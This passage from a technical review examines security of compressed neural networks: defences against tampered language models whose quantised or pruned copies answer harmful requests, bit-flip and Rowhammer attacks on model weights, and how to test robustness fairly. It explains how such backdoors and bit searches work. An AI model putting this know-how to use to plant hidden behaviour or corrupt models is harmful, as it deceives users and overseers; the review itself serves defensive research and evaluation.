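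| Defence | Harmful requests answered, older attack | Success of large-weight attack | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 68.2% | 54.8% |
| Random noise | 0.0% | 58.7% | 55.5% |
| QVec | 0.0% | 65.6% | 49.9% |
| QuantGuard | 0.0% | 69.4% | 56.2% |
| ReQOR, small | 3.3% | 6.9% | 57.1% |
| ReQOR, full | 1.1% | 0.3% | 58.0% |

ReQOR is the only one of these defences that worked well against both attacks. The small version used about 3% more memory. The full version raised memory use from 2.8 to 4.9 GiB on average, which loses much of the saving from quantisation. Correcting 32 random directions hardly helped, so the choice of directions matters.

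But Seo and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about ReQOR. Such an attacker could try to make the harmful difference show up only weakly on ordinary prompts, so that ReQOR would miss it. An attack with a trigger, like AgentQ, might already have this effect.

### Protecting a pruned model

Egashira and colleagues tried two changes to pruning itself. One used harmful requests paired with refusals as the calibration data. The other restored some of the deleted weights, either the exact ones the attacker had used for the correction or the ones that seemed most likely to have been used for it. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered at 50% sparsity, or at 45% sparsity when weights were restored.

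| Model and method | No defence | Safety calibration | Exact weights restored | Likeliest weights restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 36.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda | 92.3% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 35.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B, SparseGPT | 89.3% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 54.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Wanda | 80.7% | 86.7% | 5.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 86.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 34.0% |
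| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | 93.0% | 90.3% | 14.0% | 75.3% |

Safety calibration worked with SparseGPT, probably because SparseGPT uses the calibration data to adjust the weights it keeps, whereas Wanda uses the data only to decide which weights to delete. Safety calibration lowered SparseGPT's scores on ordinary benchmarks by 3 to 4 points. It also requires knowing what to protect, so examples of refusals would probably do little against a hidden advertisement.

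Restoring the exact weights works because the attack depends on their removal. In the toy example, putting back the ten small weights makes the total zero again. But a real user doesn't know which weights to restore. The attack changes the pruning scores of the weights it uses, so restoring the lowest-scoring ones misses some of them.

Further training can remove the behaviour too, if the user knows what to look for. A few steps of training on a mixture of ordinary examples and refusals brought the pruned Qwen model's harmful answers close to zero, but training on ordinary examples alone didn't help.

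### Has anyone found a real case?

Researchers created the tampered models in all the attacks described here, and none of their papers identifies a malicious model released by someone else. Liu and Yan say they do not claim that any public model is poisoned. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no such models exist, because a tampered model would pass the full-precision tests that people usually run. A user who saw the compressed copy misbehave might also blame ordinary compression damage.

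## Does compression change the damage done by flipping stored bits?

Quantising weights to integers limits the damage that one flipped bit can do, but it doesn't make a network safe. An attacker who chose the bits carefully could ruin an 8-bit image classifier by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. Pruned networks can have another weakness, because they may store the position of each remaining weight as well as its value, and a flip can corrupt either.

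Bits sometimes flip by accident, for example because of radiation or unstable voltage. An attacker can also flip them using Rowhammer, which rapidly accesses neighbouring memory cells. The input and the model file on disk stay the same, so inspecting them would not reveal the flips.

### Why the number format matters

In the usual code for signed numbers, an 8-bit integer is:

w = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + b₀

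Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight can change it by at most 128 rounding steps. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight stored as 85, which is 01010101 in binary. Flipping the first bit subtracts 128 and leaves −43. With a rounding step of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.85 to −0.43.

A floating-point weight has no such limit, because of its exponent bits. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2⁻³. In 32-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, so the weight becomes 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, or about 5 × 10³⁷. Any weight between −2 and 2 has a zero in that position, so the same flip can greatly enlarge almost every weight in a typical network.

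Hong and colleagues tested single bit flips in 19 image classifiers. In most of the networks, 40% to 50% of the weights had a bit that, when flipped alone, cut the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. Every network had at least one bit whose flip cut accuracy by more than 90%. The share of vulnerable weights is about half because ReLU activations tend to erase the effect of a large negative weight. Replacing ReLU with an activation function that lets negative numbers through raised the share in one digit classifier from 50% to 99%. Quantising or binarising the weights of a digit classifier reduced the share to 1–2%.

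The number of exponent bits also matters. In the 16-bit format FP16, flipping the top exponent bit multiplies a small weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. BF16, also 16-bit, has as many exponent bits as the 32-bit format, so the factor is 2¹²⁸. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) put faults into language models' calculations, which is not quite the same as corrupting stored weights. The models recovered best with quantised integers, then FP16, then 32-bit numbers, and worst with BF16. BF16 probably ranks below the 32-bit format because exponent bits make up half of a BF16 number but only a quarter of a 32-bit one.

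### How an attacker chooses the bits

Flipping 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by less than 1%. Rakin and colleagues' progressive bit search, published in 2019, took the same network from 69.8% accuracy to 0.1% with 13 flips. The search uses gradients to estimate how much each flip would raise the loss L:

estimated rise in loss = (∂L/∂w) · Δw

Δw is the change the flip would make to the weight. If the gradient is −0.5 for the weight of 0.85, flipping the top bit changes the weight by −1.28, for an estimated rise in the loss of 0.64. Flipping the lowest bit changes it by only −0.01, for an estimated rise of 0.005. The gradient is reliable only for small changes, so the attacker tries the most promising flips in each layer and measures the actual loss, then keeps the most harmful flip and repeats the search on the damaged network.

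Top bits are therefore the main targets. *DeepNcode* (2024) ran 7,500 attacks using three search methods and found that 71% of the flips in 4-bit networks and 80% in 8-bit networks hit the top bit, compared with 25% and 12.5% for random flips.

Some attacks leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) made an 8-bit ResNet-18 misclassify one chosen image by flipping an average of 7.4 bits. The attack always succeeded, and accuracy on other images fell by only 0.09%, so an owner who monitored accuracy would probably not notice it.

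These searches need the model's weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) considers attackers who don't have them.

### Flipping bits on real GPUs

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, showed that Rowhammer works on the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a GPU common in workstations. They assumed that the attacker and victim shared the GPU and that the GPU's optional error correction was off. They found eight bits they could flip and used four of them to attack five image classifiers with FP16 weights.

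Two of the four bits lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight. Flipping either one reduced average accuracy from 71.3% to about 0.1%. The other two lined up with the fraction, where flips reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attacker did not need to know which weights mattered most, because trying eight randomly chosen weights with one of the harmful bits removed more than 99% of the accuracy on average. The attack did little to 32-bit models, but only because none of the eight bits lined up with their top exponent bit. The tests did not include integer weights.

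Eight usable bits would rarely be enough for an attack that needs 13 particular flips. But in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) have since produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPUs, up to 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer. At the highest rate, about one bit in 22,000 can flip. Most bits still can't be flipped, but an attacker has far more combinations to choose from, so integer weights may now be a practical target too.

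### How many flips each format withstands

Even very large language models can fail after one bit flip. *SBFA* (2025) reduced the accuracy of models stored in BF16 to nearly zero with a single flip. When the attack could change only 8-bit integer weights, one flip was often enough, though some models needed up to seven. *SilentStriker* (2025) attempted the harder task of making a model's answers wrong while keeping its text fluent. On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell sharply after about 20 flips when its weights were stored as 8-bit integers, and after about 40 when they were stored in FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format.

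| Model | Format | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 32-bit or 16-bit floating point | 1 |
| ResNet-18 | 8-bit integers | 13 |
| Language models | BF16 | 1 |
| Language models | 8-bit integers, only these attacked | 1 to 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text kept fluent | 8-bit integers | About 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text kept fluent | FP4 | About 40 |

The attacks had different aims, so these numbers are only roughly comparable. They are also upper limits on the flips needed, since a better search might need fewer.

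Larger models withstand more flips in some tests. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), 5,000 flips left a model with 1.5 billion weights at 4.8% accuracy and one with 70 billion at 58.4%. The paper attributes the difference to the larger model's redundancy, but the same number of flips also affects a much smaller share of its weights. In addition, SBFA broke both small and large models with one flip.

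Quantised models usually keep some floating-point values, and SBFA typically needed only one flip when it could attack those too. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, explain why the scale is a weak point. A quantised layer often reconstructs its weights as:

ŵ = S · (w − Z)

Quantization represents each weight as S(w − Z), where w is the stored integer, Z is an integer offset and S is a floating-point scale. Flipping a bit in w changes one weight, but flipping a bit in S changes every weight in the layer. In a layer with a million 8-bit weights, an 8-bit Z and a 32-bit S, only one bit in 200,000 belongs to S or Z. Random faults will rarely hit those bits, but an attacker can target them. If each group of 32 four-bit weights has its own 16-bit scale, one bit in nine belongs to a scale, though each scale affects only 32 weights.

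Bacellar and colleagues also derive the damage from random flips. If each bit flips with a small probability p, the expected squared error in a neuron's output is approximately:

p · (4ᴮ − 1)/3 · ‖x‖²

B is the number of bits per weight and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. The formula measures errors in rounding steps, and in those units 4-bit weights do about 256 times better than 8-bit ones. If both formats cover the same range, however, a 4-bit step is 16 times larger, and squaring that gives 256, which cancels the advantage. The theory is therefore a good reason to prefer integers to floating point, but not to prefer 4 bits to 8.

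In tests on four small tasks, floating-point networks did no better than guessing once about one bit in 100,000 had flipped, while binary networks remained usable until about one in 1,000 had flipped.

### Flips that move a weight

Software can store a pruned network as a list of the remaining weights and their positions, leaving out the zeros. Suppose pruning leaves a neuron with one weight, 0.9, on input 2. In three-bit binary, the position is 010. Flipping the first bit gives 110, or 6, so the neuron now multiplies input 6 by 0.9 and ignores input 2. Storing the weight as an integer wouldn't prevent this, because the flip changes the position and not the weight.

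*SparseBFA* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2022) introduces an attack that flips only the bits storing the weights' positions. The attack selects the weights that seem most important, tries every bit flip in their positions, keeps the most harmful one and repeats. The table shows the average number of flips it needed to reduce accuracy below 11% on CIFAR-10 or below 1% on Tiny ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Sparsity | Original accuracy | Flips, any layer | Flips, without first and last layers |
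|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 86.8% | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 1.0 | 12.8 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 90.1% | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 94.4% | 60.2% | 3.2 | 11.8 |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 92.5% | 43.9% | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Random flips in the positions did little damage. Lee and Chandrakasan report that sparser networks were more vulnerable because, they say, the attack has more flips to choose from. That seems doubtful, since a sparser network stores fewer positions. It is more likely that each remaining weight matters more. Lee and Chandrakasan did not compare the pruned networks with dense originals under an equally strong attack, so the results don't show that pruning makes a network easier to ruin overall.

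The storage format probably matters too. With 2:4 sparsity, the position of each nonzero weight is stored in two bits, so flipping one of those bits can move the weight only within its group of four.

Sparse networks seem to do better against random faults. Bacellar and colleagues compared networks that used the same amount of memory and found that those with at least 90% sparsity withstood more random flips than dense ones. But they describe flipping bits in the weights and do not mention the weights' stored positions, so the test may have missed the weakness that SparseBFA exploits.

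### Faults in pruned networks with adversarial training

Dangarikar and Merkel combined pruning, adversarial training and memory faults in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (August 2026). They trained a small digit classifier to resist PGD, pruned it by up to 80% and retrained it. They then simulated faults that leave randomly chosen weights stuck at zero. The table gives the average and standard deviation over five runs, with a PGD budget of 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

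| Weights pruned | PGD, no faults | No attack, 40% faults | PGD, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 ± 0.9% | 70.4 ± 31.1% | 60.5 ± 29.5% |
| 20% | 92.3 ± 1.5% | 80.9 ± 13.8% | 71.1 ± 10.6% |
| 40% | 91.3 ± 1.3% | 93.6 ± 1.4% | 81.1 ± 4.7% |
| 60% | 92.3 ± 1.3% | 89.1 ± 7.0% | 79.0 ± 7.4% |
| 80% | 89.6 ± 1.3% | 72.4 ± 17.0% | 54.8 ± 17.8% |

They conclude that pruning did not significantly increase sensitivity to faults. This is surprising, because the 80%-pruned network had only 12% of its original weights left after the faults, compared with 60% for the unpruned one. But the results varied so much between runs that a real difference could easily go undetected in five runs. With 80% faults, every version's accuracy was close to random guessing.

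Adversarial training itself seemed to make the network more fragile. The adversarially trained network began losing accuracy at lower fault rates than an ordinary one, and the gap was clear once more than 20% of the weights had failed.

A weight stuck at zero is also a milder fault than a flipped exponent bit, because it removes one connection, much as further pruning would, and can't create an enormous value. The study therefore provides little evidence about deliberate bit flips.

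### Defences

One defence is to cap the network's activations, which limits how far an enormous value can spread. When Hong and colleagues capped the activations of an AlexNet classifier at 6, the share of weights vulnerable to a single bit flip fell from 47% to 3%. They warn that this often requires retraining the network from scratch.

*Understanding and Taming Deterministic Model Bit Flip Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* proposes training networks with binary weights, or with weights that cluster around a few values. In an 8-bit network, one flip can change a weight from 5 quantization steps to −123, about 25 times the magnitude. In a binary network, a flip changes only the weight's sign, so no weight can become larger than the others, and an attacker needs more flips to do the same damage.

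Bacellar and colleagues replace weights with small lookup tables. A table with six binary inputs has 64 entries, so flipping one entry changes the output for only one of the 64 input patterns. These networks lost about 2% accuracy when 10% of their bits flipped. At that rate, the conventional networks did no better than chance. Nobody has yet shown that such tables can replace a large image or language model.

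Protecting the weights is not enough if the attacker can corrupt the program that uses them. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) attacked neural networks compiled into executable programs, including quantised ones. Flipping a single bit in the program code could ruin a network, regardless of how its weights were stored.

Error-correcting memory covers both code and weights. On the A6000, it can correct one flip in each 16-byte group and detect two, but three can go undetected. GPUHammer measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% on machine-learning tasks, and the protection also takes up about 6.5% of the memory. Error correction would have stopped the GPUHammer attack, and NVIDIA recommends it against Rowhammer. But with error correction on, GPUThor still caused about one double flip an hour, and each one crashed the GPU. Lin and colleagues also used multiple flips to take control of the machine.

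A stronger option is hardware that checks cryptographically whether data in memory has changed. In *Towards Secure Machine Learning Acceleration*, Lee (2024) built a chip for small devices that does this with a slowdown of less than 4%, though each basic arithmetic operation takes 16.5% more energy.

### Proving that no single flip matters

The verifiers described earlier check whether a changed input can fool a quantised network. BFAVerifier, by Zhang and colleagues, also allows for changed weights. It tries to prove that flipping up to four bits in any one weight or bias cannot change the network's decision, for any input within a given distance of an image.

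BFAVerifier first works out which values the flips could give each weight. In 4-bit two's complement, −1 is 1111, and one flip can turn it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. The tool tracks the possible positive and negative values through the network as two separate ranges, and calculates limits on the class scores. If these limits show that the correct class always scores highest, the weight is safe. Otherwise, the tool splits the ranges into smaller ones. It passes any weights it still can't clear to an integer-program solver, which either completes the proof or finds a harmful flip.

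Zhang and colleagues checked every weight and bias in digit classifiers with up to five hidden layers of 100 neurons, or about 130,000 parameters. For the two largest ReLU networks, they ran 720 cases covering 4-bit and 8-bit weights, several numbers of flips and several distances from the image. Their tool, BFAVerifier, proved 612 cases safe, found a harmful flip in 20, and reached the one-hour limit in the other 88.

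Smaller networks were more vulnerable to bit flips. In six 8-bit classifiers with 10 to 50 neurons per layer, a single flip could change the decision on an unaltered image in 69 of 120 cases, even though more than 99% of the parameters were safe. Small networks for aircraft collision avoidance were even more vulnerable. In 165 checks on safety properties that held before any flip, BFAVerifier found a harmful change in 133 and proved that the property would still hold in only 14.

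A developer could use the tool's list of possibly vulnerable weights to decide which ones to protect. But its proofs cover only attacks that change a single weight or bias, so they don't rule out one like the 13-flip attack on ResNet-18. Checking every pair in the largest of these networks would involve more than 8 billion combinations. Zhang and colleagues considered only single changes partly because Rowhammer attacks could rarely make several precise flips, an assumption that looks weaker since GPUThor.

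## What would a fair robustness test of a compressed network include?

A fair test attacks the compressed network that people will run, uses several kinds of attack, and counts an input as safe only if all of them fail. It also compares the result with a suitable uncompressed network, and the choice of that network can affect whether compression seems to have helped or harmed robustness. Most of these rules come from research on defences against adversarial examples, where researchers have often broken networks that did well in their designers' own tests.

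### The attacker and the file

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises testers to first state what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. The owner may keep secret only what is easy to replace and what the attacker can't work out by querying the model. A pruning mask is a poor secret by this standard, because replacing it means making and distributing a new network, and someone who buys a device may be able to copy the network inside it.

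The main test should give the attacker both the dense and the compressed weights. A tester can also study a weaker attacker who has only the dense model, but must then limit any claim of robustness to that attacker. Networks made by greedy adversarial pruning, for example, do well against the weaker attacker but badly against one who has both sets of weights.

The tester also has to say exactly which network was attacked. "4-bit" is not enough of a description, because in Kadadekar's tests of language models, one 4-bit format barely affected refusals while another greatly reduced them. A useful report identifies the file, the compression method, any calibration data, the inference software and the hardware.

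Testers who compute attacks on a simulation of the compressed network should then run the altered inputs through the real file and score its answers. When Rehman and Shafique did this with 8-bit brain-signal classifiers, the real file's accuracy under PGD differed from the simulation's by only 0.2 points for one design and 0.5 for the other. But the two versions disagreed on 2% to 5% of the attacked inputs, so the simulation was good enough for estimating accuracy but not for identifying which inputs fail.

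### Four kinds of attack

The most important attack is a direct one, which for a quantised network usually relies on the straight-through estimate. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) extended that idea to any step that has no useful gradient, using a smooth approximation of the step to compute gradients. When they also used the approximation to compute the network's output, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

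The second attack is computed on the dense parent and transferred to the compressed network. Transferred attacks are usually weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't normally disprove a claim that a network keeps 50% accuracy or less. They can be stronger when the attacker has a nearly identical network that is easier to attack, as is often the case with the dense parent of an 8-bit copy. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend transferring examples that the first network misclassifies with high confidence, rather than examples like DeepFool's that only just cross the decision boundary.

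A fair test would also include attacks that don't use gradients. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least one that uses the model's confidence scores and one that uses only its final answer. The second kind still works if rounding has made the scores uninformative, but it is slow. Attacks without gradients often need more than 100,000 queries per input, so a failure after a few hundred is weak evidence that the network is robust.

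A differential attack, such as DIVA or Spear, is worth adding if engineers will use the dense model to investigate failures.

Running more attacks helps only if they work differently. PGD and the basic iterative method, for example, differ only in their starting point, so if one fails, the other probably will too.

### Checking that the attacks work

If an attack fails, either the network is robust or the attack is faulty. A few cheap checks can help to tell these apart.

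One check is to give the attack more steps. Tramèr's group re-tested an ensemble of networks that vote on each image. Its designers had reported 48% accuracy under attacks with 10 steps. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%, and using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, but further steps made no difference. Repeating the attack from new random starting points lowered accuracy to 7%. PGD appeared unable to reduce it further, but adding an attack that starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original reduced accuracy to zero.

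Another check is to raise the budget until the attack has to succeed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image plain grey, so no network can do better than guessing. If measured accuracy is still above chance, the attack isn't working.

A fair test should also check that many-step attacks reduce accuracy more than one-step attacks, and that direct attacks reduce it more than random noise, gradient-free attacks or transferred attacks. Athalye and colleagues describe thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a short string of zeros and ones. An adversarially trained network with this defence kept 80% accuracy under its designers' direct attack but only 67% under a transferred one. This showed that the direct attack was flawed, but 67% was still far too high an estimate of the network's robustness. A direct attack with a better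 approximation of the gradient reduced accuracy to 30%, less than adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

If these checks suggest gradient masking, the tester needs an adaptive attack that deals with its cause. For an overconfident network, this can be as simple as the temperature scaling that broke the binary networks. Other causes need more work. In k-Winners-Take-All, a defence based on sparse activations, each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which ones survive, so the loss jumps up and down and its gradient at any one point is a poor guide. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network with this defence using the four attacks in AutoAttack:

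| Test | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| No attack | 79.3% |
| Designers' own tests | 52.4% |
| FAB | 79.3% |
| PGD, better of two versions | 32.3% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 20.4% |
| All four attacks together | 18.5% |

FAB didn't fool the network on any extra images, while Square Attack did better than either version of PGD. Even the accuracy under the combined attacks was probably much too high. The designers had reported 50.0% accuracy for another version of the defence, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16% with their own attack. At each step they averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps.

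Averaging also works when the randomness is inside the network. Stochastic activation pruning drops neurons at random each time the network runs, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye's group averaged the gradient over 10 runs, fixed a numerical error from dividing by values close to zero, and reduced accuracy to zero at a budget of 0.031.

An adaptive attack can be simple. The EMPIR defence takes a majority vote among one full-precision network and two low-precision ones. Tramèr's group averaged the three networks' class probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD against that average, which reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. EMPIR's designers had reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget three times as large.

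AutoAttack is therefore a minimum, as its designers say. Tramèr's group argues that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each has to fit the defence. They broke all 13 defences they studied, though nearly all had already passed some kind of adaptive test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also found this problem in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they attacked 12 defences, most with almost no previously reported successful attacks, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

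### Counting the survivors

Suppose a tester attacks a compressed network on 1,000 inputs. PGD leaves 60% of them correct and a transferred attack leaves 55%. The tester can't work out robust accuracy from these two percentages, because it depends on how far the failures overlap. These counts are one possibility:

| | Correct under transferred attack | Wrong under transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
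| Correct under PGD | 480 | 120 |
| Wrong under PGD | 70 | 330 |

Only 480 inputs survived both attacks, so the figure to report is 48%. As a formula:

robust accuracy = average over inputs x of [ minimum over attacks a of correct(a, x) ]

Here correct(a, x) is 1 if the network is right about x under attack a, and 0 otherwise. With different overlap, the answer could have been anywhere from 15% to 55%.

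For a measured accuracy under attack of 48% on 1,000 inputs, the standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 51%. This interval accounts only for the random choice of test inputs, so a better attack could still lower the accuracy well below 45%.

The transferred attack found adversarial examples within the budget for the 120 inputs in the top right cell, but PGD, which had direct access to the network, did not. The tester should improve PGD and run it again before reporting anything. Carlini's group says that the strongest single attack usually comes very close to the combined figure, so a gap of 7 points would suggest that the attacks need improvement.

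Two networks can also have the same robust accuracy but fail on different inputs. Suppose the dense parent and the compressed copy each withstand the attack on 480 of 1,000 test inputs, or 48%, but only 400 of those inputs are the same. Compression has then made 80 inputs newly vulnerable and another 80 newly safe. This matters if the newly vulnerable inputs include, say, most of the stop signs.

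Using the same inputs for both networks also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attacked inputs, both networks classify 400 correctly, only the dense model classifies another 100 correctly, and only the compressed copy classifies another 60 correctly. The dense model scores 50% and the copy 46%, and the standard error of the 4-point difference is about 1.3 points. With a separate set of 1,000 inputs for each network, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and the difference could more easily be due to chance.

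### What to vary

A result at one budget, sparsity and bit-width may not hold at others. Robustness rankings can change with the budget, as HARP's and HYDRA's did in the benchmark by Piras and colleagues. They can also change with sparsity, since PwoA's ResNet-18 beat HYDRA's at 90% but fell well behind it at 99%.

*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviewed earlier studies and found that, past some level of compression, robustness usually falls before ordinary accuracy does. It makes sense to test several compression levels above and below the one a developer plans to use, since a small increase could cause a large loss of robustness.

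Training the same design again from a different random seed can also change the result, so one trained network is weak evidence about a compression method. Rehman and Shafique trained each of their classifiers with three seeds for each of nine people. They averaged the three results for each person before comparing methods, which gave them nine data points, not 27. Three networks trained on one person's brain signals provide little evidence about how the method would work for someone else. A developer releasing one particular file can worry less about seeds, because the claim is only about that file.

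Testing many compressed versions of a network raises the chance of a false positive. If 20 compressed copies are all as robust as the dense model, and a tester compares each one with it separately at the usual 5% significance level, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will seem different. Rehman and Shafique used a standard correction for this problem.

### Which network to compare it with

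These invented figures show how much the choice of comparison matters:

| Network | Weights | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense parent | 10 million | 84% | 50% |
| Pruned copy | 1 million | 82% | 46% |
| Small dense network | 1 million | 76% | 41% |
| Dense network with equal clean accuracy | 6 million | 82% | 46% |

The pruned network's robust accuracy was 4 points lower than its parent's, 5 points higher than that of a dense network of the same size, and equal to that of a dense network that matched its accuracy on unattacked inputs.

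The right comparison depends on the question. A developer who has already tested the dense model and wants to know whether the result still holds should compare the compressed network with its dense parent. Someone with a fixed amount of memory must choose between pruning a large network and training a small one, so comparing with a small dense network is more useful. For a researcher, comparing networks at equal clean accuracy helps show whether compression damages robustness in particular or just makes the network worse in general.

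Pavlitska and colleagues think that this choice explains some of the disagreement in the literature. Two of the studies they reviewed found pruned networks much more robust than small dense networks of similar size, but comparisons with the dense networks they were pruned from gave mixed results. The two main studies that reported improved robustness from pruning alone also retrained the pruned networks, and neither used PGD. A fair test would give the dense network the same extra training.

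Quantised networks are better matched by memory than by number of weights, because ten million 8-bit weights take up as much space as 2.5 million 32-bit ones. Matching by memory is also better for pruned networks that have to store the positions of their remaining weights.

Comparing only accuracy under attack can make a ruined network look better than the dense network it came from. When Rehman and Shafique pruned 70% of the weights from EEGNet, its accuracy under PGD was 24.0%, compared with 22.8% for the dense version. But its accuracy without an attack had fallen from 57.4% to 26.0%, and guessing would give 25%. Measuring the share of correct answers lost to the attack is even more misleading, since PGD removed about 60% of the dense network's correct answers and only 8% of the pruned one's. A network that gave the same answer to every input would look perfectly robust by that measure.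 Rehman and Shafique rightly treat the pruned network as over-compressed, not robust. Reporting accuracy with and without the attack, alongside the score for guessing, would make the problem obvious.

### Networks with no dense parent

Some networks use low precision from the start of training, so they have no dense original for comparison. The tester can instead train a full-precision network of the same design, or one that needs the same amount of memory, and compare robust accuracy. This shows whether low-precision training produces less robust networks, but not whether rounding made this particular network less robust.

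A good source for transferred attacks is also harder to find. A separately trained network may have different weaknesses, as Zhao and colleagues' twin digit classifiers did. A better source may be the low-precision network itself, with a smooth function in place of its rounding steps. Training often keeps full-precision weights alongside the rounded ones, and these could be another source if the developer has saved them. But nobody meant to run the network with those weights, so they are not a dense parent, and a differential attack based on them would not correspond to any check that engineers make.

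### The cost of testing many versions

The number of tests grows quickly. Three compression methods, three levels of compression and three seeds make 27 networks, and running four attacks on each at five budgets takes 540 runs. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change can cover all the budgets in one run.

Attacking language models takes much more computation. Nasr's group notes that GCG typically needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find one short piece of text. Running it for 100 harmful requests on each of ten quantised versions would take 256 million queries. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicts that, because attacks require so much computation, few outside researchers will re-test language-model defences as they did with image classifiers. *Position* (2025) adds that the problems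 have become harder to define, so it is less clear what counts as a successful attack.

A developer could save money by testing in stages. Attacks computed once on the dense model take little compute to try on every compressed copy, and the developer can immediately reject any copy on which they succeed. The remaining copies still need to be attacked directly. The developer could reserve the full set of attacks for the most widely used copies, the most heavily compressed ones and a random sample of the rest, and make no claim about the others. This would miss some vulnerable copies, but it is better than assuming that they all behave like the dense model.

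Shared tools can also reduce the work of testing. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which ranks attack implementations by how well they expose a model's worst weaknesses. A tester can use it to choose a good version of PGD, but would still have to adapt the attack to rounding or to activations that switch on and off.

### Reporting the result

Carlini's group asks researchers to release the same model they tested, because results for a different one may not match. A quantised copy counts as a different model, even if someone else made it from the published weights and kept the name. A safety score on a model card (the page that describes a released model) is therefore hard to use unless the card states the model's precision and exactly which file was tested.

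Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and mentions adversarial examples, but according to *Auto-ART* (2026) it doesn't specify an evaluation method. A developer could presumably present a test of the dense model as evidence that a product running the compressed version is robust.

It is also unclear who should test a copy that a third party has quantised. The original developer may never have seen the file, and the person who made it may not have the developer's safety tests. An outsider can download the file and attack it to expose weaknesses. But the popular GGUF collections that Liu and Tsai examined lack the records needed to rebuild their files exactly, so if one of these files turns out to be less safe than the original, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was the compression method, the settings or tampering.
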